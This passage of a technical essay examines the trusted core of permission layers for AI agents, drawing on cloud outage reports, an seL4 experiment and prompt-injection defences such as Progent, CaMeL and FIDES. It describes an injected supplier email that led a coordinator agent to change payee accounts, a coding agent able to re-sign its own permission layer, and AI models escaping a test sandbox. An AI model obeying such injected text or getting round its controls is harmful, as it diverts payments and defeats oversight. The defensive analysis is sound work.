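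A fixed set of algorithms is easier to use for the firm's approvals than on the web, because the firm controls both ends of the connection. Even with a fixed set, someone has to be able to change the core's code. WireGuard offers no choice of algorithms, but its designer can still publish an update.

Designers can also protect a system without knowing which algorithm will fail. Google recommends a hybrid key exchange, in which two computers agree on one secret with an elliptic-curve method and another with ML-KEM, then combine them. An attacker has to break both methods to read the connection. This requires extra data and code, but it seems a reasonable precaution after a week in which researchers reported new results against lattices and unspecified weaknesses in older methods.

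### Who may replace what the core trusts

A stable core therefore needs a way to replace the keys and algorithms it trusts, and its owners have to rehearse the replacement, because mechanisms that nobody uses tend to stop working. Google could give certificate authorities and websites 102 days to replace P-256 keys partly because many sites already renew their certificates several times a year, whereas replacing the DNS root key, which has changed only twice, needed three years. The comparison is imperfect, since a site that misses Google's deadline harms mainly itself, while a failed root key change could cut off the users of many resolvers at once.

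The firm can copy the most useful part of the root procedure by installing a spare public key while the first is still secure and keeping the spare's private key in a safe. If the spare uses an algorithm based on different mathematics, a single discovery is less likely to break both keys. The firm should use the spare key for some of its rehearsal updates.

That spare key can also authorise a new permission layer with no limits, so the people who hold it belong to the TCB, however rarely they use it. The operators of the root key take this power seriously and usually gather four times a year for ceremonies with outside representatives, where the key signs the working keys that will protect the root zone for the next three months, according to IANA. On the web, browser makers hold part of this power, since Google's decision about P-256 binds website owners who had no vote on it. With Secure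 Boot, Microsoft and each PC's manufacturer hold it.

In an AI system, the holder of a signing key might be a program. Many firms keep their signing keys in an online service so that software can release updates automatically. If a coding agent can ask that service to sign a new version of the permission layer, it can replace the core without finding a fault in it. The firm then has to count the agent as part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

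## Cloud outages and limits on how far a failure spreads

An update to a trusted core can do great damage even when the right people have signed it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers through its normal update channel, crashing more than eight million of them, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Google and Cloudflare had comparable failures in 2025. All three companies published detailed reports, so we can see which parts of their systems had changed and which had not.

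### Cells, staged release and shuffle sharding

Cloud operators limit how far a failure spreads partly by dividing a service into cells, independent copies that each serve some of the customers. They also release changes in stages, starting with a small group of machines and moving to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a company updates 1% of its machines, then 10%, then half and then all of them, waiting an hour between stages. A fault that crashes machines immediately will affect only 1% of them, but a good update will take three hours to reach every machine.

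Cells also protect customers from each other. One customer may attract a flood of traffic or send a request that triggers a bug. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* gives an example with eight servers. If every server can handle every customer, the harmful requests may take down one server after another until all eight have failed. If the operator instead divides the servers into four fixed pairs and assigns each customer to one pair, that customer can take down only its own pair, though this still cuts off 25% of customers. The pairs also need more spare capacity, because when one server fails, the other server in the pair has to take over all its work.

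Shuffle sharding assigns each customer two servers at random. Eight servers can form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 different pairs, so when a harmful customer takes down both of its servers, the other customers are affected as follows:

- 1 in 28 (4%) has the same two servers and loses the service.
- 12 in 28 (43%) have one of the two and can switch to their other server.
- 15 in 28 (54%) have neither and notice nothing.

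The 43% keep their service only if their software tries the other server and that server has spare capacity. The share of customers affected falls quickly as servers are added. Route 53, the domain name service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. AWS can therefore ensure that no two domains share more than two servers.

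But if the operator sends the same faulty file to all eight servers at once, every customer loses the service, no matter how the operator assigned customers to servers.

### Three outages set off by data

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches a computer for signs of attack, and part of it runs in the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files of detection rules went to all sensors without such stages, so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly to new methods of attack. The outage developed in four steps:

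1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor with a new type of rule. The rule had 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. The tests and the first four rules had a wildcard in the last field, meaning that any value would do. The program therefore never looked for the missing value.
3. On 19 July, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the last field. A separate program that validates rules approved it, because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
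4. Sensors tried to read the missing value, read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Customers who had chosen to stay a version or two behind still received it if their version dated from February or later. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, so someone had to delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of sensors were back online ten days later.

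The company corrected the number of values and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It now tests each field with specific values, releases rules in stages and lets customers decide when to install them.

Google's Service Control is more like the permission layer in the firm's case, since it checks whether requests to Google's cloud services are authorised and within their quotas. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's full report on the outage of 12 June 2025. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The problem didn't show up during the release because the new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. Someone later made such a change, and the new policy contained blank fields. Google's database copied the policy around the world within seconds,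 and Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had prepared a switch to turn off this part of the service, and applied it everywhere within 40 minutes. But in Iowa, the restarting programs all read the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's public status page had also gone down, and the first notice to customers appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Google promised to copy such data in stages, keep new code in critical programs switched off until engineers enable it for one group at a time, and make restarting programs wait for random intervals.

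Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its programs scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The program reads a list of the traits its scoring model uses, which Cloudflare updates across its whole network every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, engineers were giving users of an internal database more precise permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). After this change, the query that built the list returned many duplicates. The list grew from its usual 60 or so entries to more than the program's limit of 200. The newer version of Cloudflare's software couldn't handle the error and stopped serving pages that needed a score.

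The engineers had made the database change gradually, but the lists it produced still went to the whole network. The gradual change also made the fault harder to diagnose. The query ran every five minutes on either an updated or an old part of the database, so the network kept failing and recovering, and the engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic flowed again after about three hours, once they had restored an old list.

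A second outage on 5 December affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). It too followed a configuration change that reached the network almost instantly.

By May 2026 Cloudflare had built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes in stages, monitors their effects and automatically undoes harmful ones. The company also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and updates the copies for free customers first. AI reviewers check new code against written rules, one of which bans the instruction that stopped the program in November. Cloudflare says these changes would have prevented both outages. This is plausible because they address the known causes, but it is the company's assessment of its own repairs.

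### Whether "seldom changes" covers data

| | CrowdStrike | Google Cloud | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the code | One value missing | Could not handle blank fields | Could not handle a long list |
| Data that exposed it | Rule that needed the value | Policy with blank fields | List with duplicates |
| Release of code | In stages | Region by region | In stages |
| Release of data | All sensors | Worldwide within seconds | Whole network, every few minutes |

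All three companies treated code as dangerous and data as fairly safe. CrowdStrike stresses in both its reports that the file was configuration data, not code. But data determines which parts of a program run and what they process. CrowdStrike's faulty code had run for nearly five months before a rule triggered the fault. Google's had been in place for two weeks but had never run, so its time in service was no evidence that it worked. CrowdStrike's unused 21st field resembles the TLS version number that stayed the same for years.

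Outside certification has the same limit. Microsoft's certification programme tests each version of CrowdStrike's sensor with the rule files that exist at the time, so it could not have covered a file written months later.

A designer who promises that a core will rarely change therefore has to say whether the promise covers its rules. In the firm's case it can't, because employees add suppliers every week. If an employee leaves a supplier's payment limit blank, the permission layer could crash, refuse to pay that supplier, or treat the blank as no limit. Its designers should decide which before it happens.

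A proof like seL4's would rule out the kind of memory error that crashed the sensors, provided it covered every file the program might receive, but it would not protect the firm from a valid rule that blocks all payments. To guard against such a rule, the firm needs to release rules in stages and keep the previous set ready to restore.

Staged release also delays new rules, which are often urgent. Cloudflare says it updates its list so often because attackers keep changing their tactics. If someone has taken over a supplier's bank account, the firm doesn't want to wait three hours for every copy of the permission layer to block it. One solution is to build an emergency stop into the code in advance and test it regularly, so that an urgent ban never runs untested code. Google could apply its switch quickly because the switch already existed.

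### A failure caused by load

Microsoft (2026) traced its email outage of 12 November 2026 to a hidden defect in the version of Windows on the gateway servers that connect users to its email service. No new data triggered the outage. Spiker (2026) reports in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that the change that caused it began rolling out in July and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

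Three ordinary conditions then coincided. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Some servers stopped responding, and the system automatically sent their traffic to the rest.

This can make things worse. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and are each handling 80. If two fail, the other eight can just handle the load, at 100 each. If a third fails, the remaining seven receive about 114 each and fail too. At the worst point of Microsoft's outage, more than 80% of its gateway servers were unresponsive. ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that servers returning to service "were immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic".

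Staged release would have caught this defect only if the early stages had included a very heavy load. Long service is weak evidence of how a system will behave under new conditions, as with the Boeing 747's control laws. The number of AI agents can grow quickly, and a permission layer that has handled ten agents for a year may never have received a thousand requests at once.

Cells can also be less independent than they look. In October 2026 a power failure hit one of the three zones of Google's London region. According to Google Cloud (2026), work moved automatically to the other two zones and used up their spare capacity, and some services there also depended on components in the zone that had lost power. The backup generators had failed to start because of faulty control logic. The site's main and standby controllers ran the same logic and read the same sensors, so neither detected the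 outage. A second copy of a permission layer would likewise be little help against a mistake in the code or rules that both copies use.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a check stops working, a system can fail open, and actions continue unchecked, or fail closed, and everything stops. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours failing closed. Cloudflare's login service failed closed in November 2025. Users whose logins failed never reached the applications behind it, but those who had already logged in could continue.

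Cloudflare's older software kept serving pages but gave every request a bot score of zero, which marks the visitor as a bot. Websites that blocked bots therefore turned away real people. A similar fault in a permission layer might rate every payment as low-risk, and the firm might not notice for days because nothing would crash.

After the June 2025 outage, Google promised to make Service Control fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one of its checks stops working. This is sensible for quotas, because a customer who exceeds one for an hour does limited harm, but it would be reckless for authorisation, because anyone who could break the check could then read other people's data. Google did not say which checks the promise covers.

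Failing open can also do harm after seeming to work. Pingoru (2025) reprints a Google report on an incident in July 2025, when part of a network lost contact with the equipment that controls it. The network failed open and kept running without affecting customers. Soon afterwards its layout changed, and with nothing to direct the traffic properly, some links became congested and lost data.

Cloudflare now prefers a third option, which it calls failing stale. If the program can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last one that worked. If there isn't one, it fails open or closed, depending on whether a reduced service would be better than none. The firm's permission layer could likewise keep using its last working supplier list when a new one is damaged. But if the new list was meant to remove a supplier whose account a thief had taken over, the old one would let payments to the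 thief continue. The layer should therefore warn people that its rules are out of date and, after a set time, stop making payments.

A service similar to a shared core for AI models has already failed. On 27 February 2026 a configuration change disrupted the safety filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini models. Customers received errors from at least seven models for 1 hour and 58 minutes, until engineers restored the old configuration and added capacity. Google's account doesn't mention any unfiltered answers, so the system seems in effect to have failed closed. The outage also affected the AI agent that answers Google Cloud's support requests.

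### Security software in the Windows kernel

The CrowdStrike failure stopped whole computers because the faulty code ran in the kernel. The obvious remedy is to move security products out of the kernel, which would apply the microkernel argument to one kind of software without replacing Windows.

CrowdStrike gives several reasons for running in the kernel. A kernel driver can detect new programs starting and files changing across the whole system, and it can block a malicious file before it reaches the disk. It also loads early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. The company said in August 2024 that it moved functions out of the kernel as Windows made this possible, but that "significant work remains" before a robust product could do without a kernel driver. CrowdStrike has an interest in defending its design, but a product outside the kernel can only use the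 information and controls that Windows provides.

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that it would give selected security companies a private preview of a new Windows platform the following month, so they could start building products that run outside the kernel. This moves part of the work to Microsoft, because Windows has to offer an interface through which an ordinary program can watch and block others. The code behind that interface becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the interface may also become hard to change.

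Moving the sensor out of the kernel also forces a choice between failing open and failing closed. When the sensor crashes in the kernel, the computer stops, which is disastrous for a hospital but also prevents malware from running. When it crashes outside the kernel, the computer can continue without protection, so an attacker who knows how to crash the sensor can disable that protection. Windows could restart the sensor within seconds and block new programs until it is running again. This would probably be better for most office computers, but a machine that controls dangerous equipment might need stricter rules.

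### One core for many agents

Suppose the firm now has 500 agents, all using the same permission layer. If the layer fails closed, all 500 stop at once, including one that is halfway through moving a database. If it fails open, all 500 can act unchecked, which gives attackers a reason to crash it. An attacker might use a forged invoice to get an agent to send a malformed request that crashes the layer, and the agent could then pay anyone.

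The firm should therefore choose whether to fail open or closed separately for each kind of action. Payments and deletions should fail closed. Looking up a public web page could fail open, if the agent has no secrets it might reveal in the request. The agent moving the database needs a safe stopping point that it can reach without new permissions.

Someone must also be able to repair the layer while it is down. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own products, so an outage can lock out the engineers who need to fix it. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise access to 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026. Such emergency access is part of the TCB, like the firm's spare key. If the firm relies on AI agents for repairs, those agents may be among the 500 that have stopped.

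If all 500 agents repeat their requests every second after a failure, they may overload the layer as soon as it restarts, as happened to Google's database in Iowa. The usual remedy is randomised exponential backoff. Each program waits about one second before its second attempt, then two, four and eight seconds before later ones, with some random variation so that the programs don't all retry at once. The layer should also enforce a limit on requests, because it can't rely on all 500 agents to wait.

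The firm could also divide the layer into cells, each with its own copy. With ten copies and 50 agents on each, a malformed request that crashed one copy would stop 10% of the agents. The firm could send new rules to one copy first and watch what happens to its 50 agents. If each agent instead had two copies chosen at random, there would be 45 possible pairs, and a request that crashed both of one agent's copies would stop only about 1 in 45 of the other agents.

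But some rules only work if the copies share information. Suppose the firm limits its total payments to 100,000 euros a day. If each of the ten copies counts only its own payments, the agents could spend up to a million euros a day. Giving each copy a limit of 10,000 euros would prevent this, but a copy would then refuse any payment that exceeded its own limit, even if the others had money left. A shared total avoids both problems, but it creates a new component that every copy depends on. Google's quota data likewise spread around the world so quickly because a customer's quota applies across all regions. The hundred agents that split one transfer into payments of 4,900 euros are also much harder to catch if their requests go to ten copies that don't compare records.

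## A team of AI agents on a verified kernel

A permission layer that serves many agents has to identify which agent is making a request and check what that agent is allowed to do. Operating system kernels have long done this for ordinary programs, so Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, ran a team of AI agents on the seL4 kernel and used it to control which tools each agent could call. This is the most direct test so far of running AI agents on a very small core.

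The team pays the suppliers of a small firm. An email agent reads supplier email, an invoice agent compares each invoice with the firm's orders and receipts, an approval agent approves payments, and a payment agent makes them. A coordinator takes requests from the user, hands out work and maintains the bank's list of payees. The agents share five tools: the inbox, the firm's records, a calculator, a ledger of who did what, and the bank.

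Each agent and each tool runs in its own protection domain, with separate memory and its own access capabilities. An agent can call a tool only through a channel that the builder has given its domain. The email agent has a single channel, to the inbox. Alhindi divided the bank into four functions, each with its own channel, so neither the approval agent nor the payment agent can do the other's job.

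### One payment request

Suppose the approval agent has approved an invoice. The payment then takes five steps:

1. The coordinator writes the task into a region of memory that it shares with the payment agent. The payment agent can read this region but not write to it, and no other agent has access, so it knows who sent the task.
2. The payment agent's program sends the task and a list of its tools to a language model outside the system. The model's reply names the bank's pay function, a recipient and an amount.
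3. The program invokes its access capability for that function. The kernel looks in the agent's own table of access capabilities, and refuses the call if the slot is empty.
4. If the slot is filled, the kernel switches to the bank's domain and delivers a badge with the call. The badge is a number that identifies the agent and the function, and the agent can't change it.
5. The bank makes the payment and records which agent requested it.

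The same request from the email agent would fail at step 3, regardless of any instructions in a forged invoice. But the kernel checks only whether an agent may call a function, not the recipient or the amount.

Processor time also requires an access capability. Each agent has a budget of 20 milliseconds per scheduling period, and the time a tool spends on a call counts against the caller's budget. A hijacked agent that floods the bank with calls therefore uses up its own budget without reducing the other agents' time.

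The permissions come from a short policy file, which a generator turns into a description of the whole system. No new channel can appear after the system starts, so most of the rules are fixed along with the code. Giving the invoice agent another tool means building a new version and restarting. The list of payees, however, is ordinary data inside the bank tool, and the coordinator can change it at any time.

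### A team that breaks a rule its members keep

A complete list of permissions can still be too long for a person to check. This small team needs 22 protection domains, half of them for drivers and network software, and the report listing its access capabilities is 60,207 lines long. So Alhindi wrote a program that checks the whole team before it starts.

The program applies a rule of thumb from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input (U), it can access private data or sensitive systems (P), and it can change something or communicate with the outside (C). An agent that needs all three should work under supervision.

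| Agent | U | P | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Inbox | – | – |
| Invoice | – | Records | Ledger |
| Coordinator | – | Bank status | Payees, ledger, stopping agents |
| Approval | – | Records | Approvals, ledger |
| Payment | – | Bank status | Payments, ledger |

No agent has all three properties, so each one passes alone. But agents also pass text to each other. The program draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to memory that the second reads, or to a tool that the second reads from. It then follows the arrows. Let *R*(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, *R*(P) the set that private data can reach, and *F*(*a*) the functions that agent *a* can call. The team breaks the rule if

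there is an agent *a* in *R*(U) ∩ *R*(P) such that *F*(*a*) includes a function of type C.

Here, text from an email can pass from the email agent to the invoice agent, and from there to the coordinator. It can also reach the approval and payment agents, which read the notes that the invoice agent writes in the ledger. All four see private data and can change something, so the team fails.

The arrows are reliable because they come from the same description that the kernel enforces, but a person still has to decide which functions count as U, P or C. The rule is also coarse. It flags the invoice agent, whose only power is to write in the ledger, just as it flags the agent that can make payments.

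Alhindi then tested whether text travels along these paths. The test email came from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the mailbox. It contained a genuine invoice that matched an order, and a note that announced a new bank account and told any AI assistant to enter it before approving the invoice. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs. In 7 of those, the coordinator changed the supplier's account, and in one it also replaced the accounts of two honest suppliers. No money went to the attacker, because the approvals had used the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one. The kernel had worked as specified, since the coordinator was allowed to change payees.

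The fix was to replace the email agent with a parser, an ordinary program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email and discards the rest. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. If the two teams were equally vulnerable, all seven affected runs would come from the same team by chance only about 1% of the time.

The parser now belongs to the trusted computing base. The check passes the new team because it treats the parser's output as safe, so someone has to make sure that it is. If the supplier field accepted any text, for example, an attacker could put an instruction there. The parser also discards genuine notices of a new bank account, so someone at the firm would have to enter the new account another way.

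A parser doesn't help a team that has to read free text, such as customers' complaints. For such a team, Alhindi suggests cutting links between agents, or removing private data or the power to act from the agents that the text can reach. Meta's rule would also permit the original team if a person approved each change to the payee list, though Meta warns that people may approve such requests without checking them.

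### Narrow permissions on AgentDojo

One email and one team are a small sample, so Alhindi also used the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It gives an agent a task in a simulated workplace, bank, chat service or travel agency, and hides an attacker's instruction in data that the agent will read. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. One attacker's goal is to have the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Ordinary code then checks the simulated world for whether the agent did the task and whether the attack succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the injected text might mislead it too.

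Alhindi ran the banking suite, which combines 16 tasks with 9 attacks, and the chat suite, which combines 21 tasks with 5 attacks. Alhindi ran each of the resulting 249 cases (144 + 105) three times. In one configuration the agent had a channel for every function, and in the other it had channels only for the functions the task needed.

| | Every function | Only those needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks that succeed by fooling the model | 48% | 7% |
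| Tasks done under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks done without an attack | 68% | 58% |

Moving the agent to seL4 made little difference by itself, since attacks succeeded in 52% of cases on the ordinary version of AgentDojo. With narrow permissions, the model under attack attempted 2,095 calls to functions it didn't have permission to call, and the kernel blocked all of them.

The drop in completed tasks from 68% to 58% isn't statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily miss a real loss of that size. Some loss is plausible because the model still saw a list of every function and sometimes chose one that the kernel refused.

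An attack may also fail because the fooled model carries it out badly. Alhindi therefore tested hostile code too, replacing the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. With every function available, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. With narrow permissions, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 attacks (73%) and the other 67 (27%) succeeded. The 27% is a better guide to what the permissions guarantee than the 7%, because the 7% also depends on how badly the model carried out attacks that its permissions allowed.

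The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the 48% may not describe current agents. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) measured 6.8% on the full benchmark for the newer Claude Sonnet 4 without any added defence, though an attacker might still succeed with other wording. The permissions were also a best case, because Alhindi took them from the benchmark's reference solutions. A firm that has to grant permissions before it knows the task would probably grant more.

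The experiment also doesn't show that the core had to be seL4. Ordinary software enforcing the same permissions would probably have stopped the same calls, because no attack in AgentDojo targets the enforcing program, but Alhindi didn't test this. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence that has the model list the tools it needs at the start, then removes the rest. It cut successful injections from 152 to 20. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) likewise found that a list of allowed tools written by a language model gave much of the benefit of a more elaborate system.

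The case for seL4 therefore depends on its proofs and on the threat of attackers who target the enforcement itself. Alhindi cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the proxy that was the environment's only way out.

### The right function, the wrong recipient

Every attack that succeeded under the narrow permissions used only functions that the user's task needed. About half used the function for sending money, which the agent held to pay a bill, to send money to the attacker. The access capability let the agent send money but did not restrict who received it. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), login credentials have the same limitation, since a valid credential may admit an agent to a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

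*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confinement, which ensures that every action is checked, from authorization, which determines whether to allow it. The system guarantees confinement whatever the agent does, as long as the monitor and the computer beneath it work correctly. Hempel and colleagues can only measure how well it authorizes actions. Three systems are designed to improve authorization by examining what a call contains or where its contents came from.

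Progent, which Shi and colleagues developed, adds rules about arguments, the values that an agent passes to a function. For example, a rule may allow messages only to Alice. Any call that no rule allows fails. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current rules *P* allow, revised rules *P′* take effect automatically only if

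*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, checks this condition. Any revision that would allow a new call needs approval, so an injected instruction can't silently widen the agent's permissions. In tests by Shi and colleagues, only 6% of revisions needed approval. But narrower permissions aren't always safer. If the rules initially allow payments to anyone, a revision that allows payments only to the attacker also meets the condition.

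CaMeL separates the plan from the data. A language model writes a program from the user's request alone, before it reads anything an attacker could have changed. A special interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes. An email can supply a value but can't add a step to the program, and a policy can refuse a payment whose recipient came from an email.

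FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything the agent derives from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, the planning model sees only a variable name in its place. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and extract what the task needs. The rules can require that a message's recipient be chosen using only trusted data, while allowing untrusted text in the body.

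These rules can stop a payment to the attacker, but they also make it hard to pay the bill, because the correct account number is in an untrusted file too. With its rules on, FIDES let no real injection through, but it completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an undefended agent. Costa and colleagues found that most of the failures were intended, since many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file.

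The firm can avoid this conflict by taking only the supplier's name from the invoice and looking up the account number in its approved list. The list is a trusted source only as long as nobody can use an agent to change it, as the malicious email did in Alhindi's test. A false invoice from an approved supplier is harder to catch, because both the function and the account are correct. Someone has to compare the invoice with what the firm received.

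### Results for CaMeL, Progent and FIDES

Two studies from 2026 reran Progent and CaMeL on the full AgentDojo benchmark. Hempel and colleagues tested them with several agent models, and *SecureClaw* used adapted versions of the original software.

| Test | Measure | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hempel and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Attacks that succeed | 47.0% | 11.5% | 0.2% |
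| | Tasks done without an attack | 82.7% | 78.2% | 38.0% |
| Hempel and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B | Attacks that succeed | 28.3% | 5.4% | 0.4% |
| | Tasks done without an attack | 87.0% | 82.1% | 40.4% |
| *SecureClaw* | Attacks that succeed | – | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| | Tasks done without an attack | – | 60.8% | 29.9% |

Earlier results were better. Shi and colleagues reported that Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) puts CaMeL's task completion rate at 77%. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the models and settings differ and Hempel and colleagues had nobody available to approve a blocked action. But in both reruns, CaMeL stopped almost every attack and completed about half as many tasks as Progent.

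When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, the agent completed about 52% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, compared with 82% for an undefended agent. They labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A firm that doesn't know where attacks will come from would have to either label more data as untrusted, which would block more work, or risk missing an attack.

AgentDojo also suits defences that plan ahead. In AgentDyn, another benchmark, the agent can discover the necessary steps only as it works. With no attack, an agent using Progent completed 6.7% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 53.3% for an undefended agent. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of that comparison because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins.

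Hempel and colleagues' own system, KAIROS, completes more tasks because it can postpone a decision. If its rules can't settle whether to allow an action, KAIROS holds the action back while the agent continues, and a second language model decides later. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, 2.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 85.1% of tasks without an attack. When KAIROS refused every doubtful action instead, the agent completed only 42.7%. However, the second model reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to persuade it. In a separate test where attackers adapted their wording to the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, about the same as for Progent.

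### What has to work correctly

Besides the kernel, Alhindi has to trust the generator, the description it produces, the tools, the device drivers and a supervisor program that can stop agents. He also has to trust the relay, a program that carries text between the agents and the language model. The relay runs outside seL4 on the host computer, where it holds the key to the model service and has access to every conversation. It is the agents' only connection to the outside, as the faulty proxy was for the OpenAI models.

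The whole prototype runs on QEMU, a program that emulates an Arm computer, and QEMU rather than the kernel restricts which network addresses the agents can reach. The trusted computing base therefore includes QEMU and the host's operating system, which together are far larger than seL4. The kernel's proofs don't cover this build because it is a debugging version and uses a scheduler that the proofs exclude on Arm. Alhindi didn't measure performance, since timings on an emulated computer would mean little.

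Checking arguments or data flow would enlarge the core further:

- Progent needs a program that checks calls against the rules, and Z3, which is many times the size of seL4. It also relies on a language model to write sensible rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that its guarantees depend on those rules being correct and complete.
- CaMeL needs an interpreter for part of the Python language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexibility makes strong guarantees about data flow difficult, and recommends a simpler language designed for security. CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as an ordinary agent.
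- FIDES needs correct labels on every source of data, code around each tool to attach them, and a planner that carries them along. *Flowsh* (2026) extends such labels to an agent's command line, which made tasks take 25% to 34% longer.

Where these checks run affects how much harm a mistake in them can do. Alhindi suggests putting them in a trusted protection domain that no agent can bypass. A fault in Progent's comparison might then let the payment agent pay the wrong account, but the kernel would still prevent the email agent from making payments. The firm could also revise the argument checks without changing the kernel.

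*Tether* (2026) instead gives machine-checked proofs about the rule checker. But it runs on an ordinary operating system, so its trusted computing base includes the host's kernel, the software that traces the agent's actions, the network proxy and the code that works out what a command will do.

### Agents that create other agents

The whole-team check works only if the builder fixes the team in advance. That suits an accounts office, but many coding agents create helpers as they work. seL4 can create and withdraw access capabilities while it runs. But then nobody can read the complete set of permissions before the system starts, and the analysis has to cover every change.

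One solution is to give each new agent only some of the permissions its creator may hand out. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) set an upper limit on permissions before a coding agent reads any files. A language model proposes this limit from the user's request and the names of the files, and ordinary code checks and freezes it. When the main agent creates a helper, the harness grants only the requested permissions that fall within the limit. For example, a helper that runs tests may be unable to edit the program.

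The injected action took place 3 times in 75 test runs, compared with 33 to 47 times under three other arrangements. The agents completed 68 of 75 repairs, about as many as without the restriction. But Bouras and colleagues note that a permitted test command can run untrusted code from the project, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

Narrowing a new agent's permissions limits what it may do, but not what its text may cause another agent to do. A coordinator that can't read email could create a helper that can, and the helper's answer could contain an attacker's instruction from an email. CaMeL has the same problem if each agent has its own copy, because one agent's instructions to another can include text from a tool. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an extension that sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

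Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, also restricts combinations of actions across a whole session. A set of permissions *S* has four parts: resources *R*, kinds of action *A*, kinds of data *D* and forbidden combinations of actions *X*. When one agent delegates to another, the new permissions are

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The first three parts can only shrink, and forbidden combinations can be added to the list but not removed. In tests on AgentDojo that inserted the attacker's calls directly, the rate of data theft fell from 75–100%, depending on the suite, to zero. The agent's task completion rate also fell, by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points depending on the setting. The program has 2,500 lines, but it relies on separate services for identity, approvals and records. Muruaga did not design it to judge whether a single permitted action is the right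 one.

For the accounts-payable team, such a restriction could forbid changes to the payee list in any session where an agent has read supplier email. That would have prevented the changes in all seven affected runs, but the firm would need a separate session to enter a supplier's genuine new account.

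## Permission layers in deployed AI agent systems

A firm whose tools need Linux can't easily move its agents to seL4, so some companies have built permission layers on top of Linux. One of these is OpenShell, an open-source program from the chip maker NVIDIA that runs each agent in a sandbox and initially gives it no network access. Red Hat's *Beyond container boundaries* lists Google, GitHub, Docker, SAP and Dell among OpenShell's other backers. Red Hat includes OpenShell in its AI platform as a developer preview.

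NVIDIA (2026) divides OpenShell into four components:

- The gateway creates and removes sandboxes and manages their policies.
- The supervisor checks the agent's outgoing requests and controls its use of passwords and other credentials. Each sandbox has its own supervisor.
- The sandbox restricts which files the agent can open and what its programs can do.
- The policy prover checks whether a policy stays within limits that the organisation has set.

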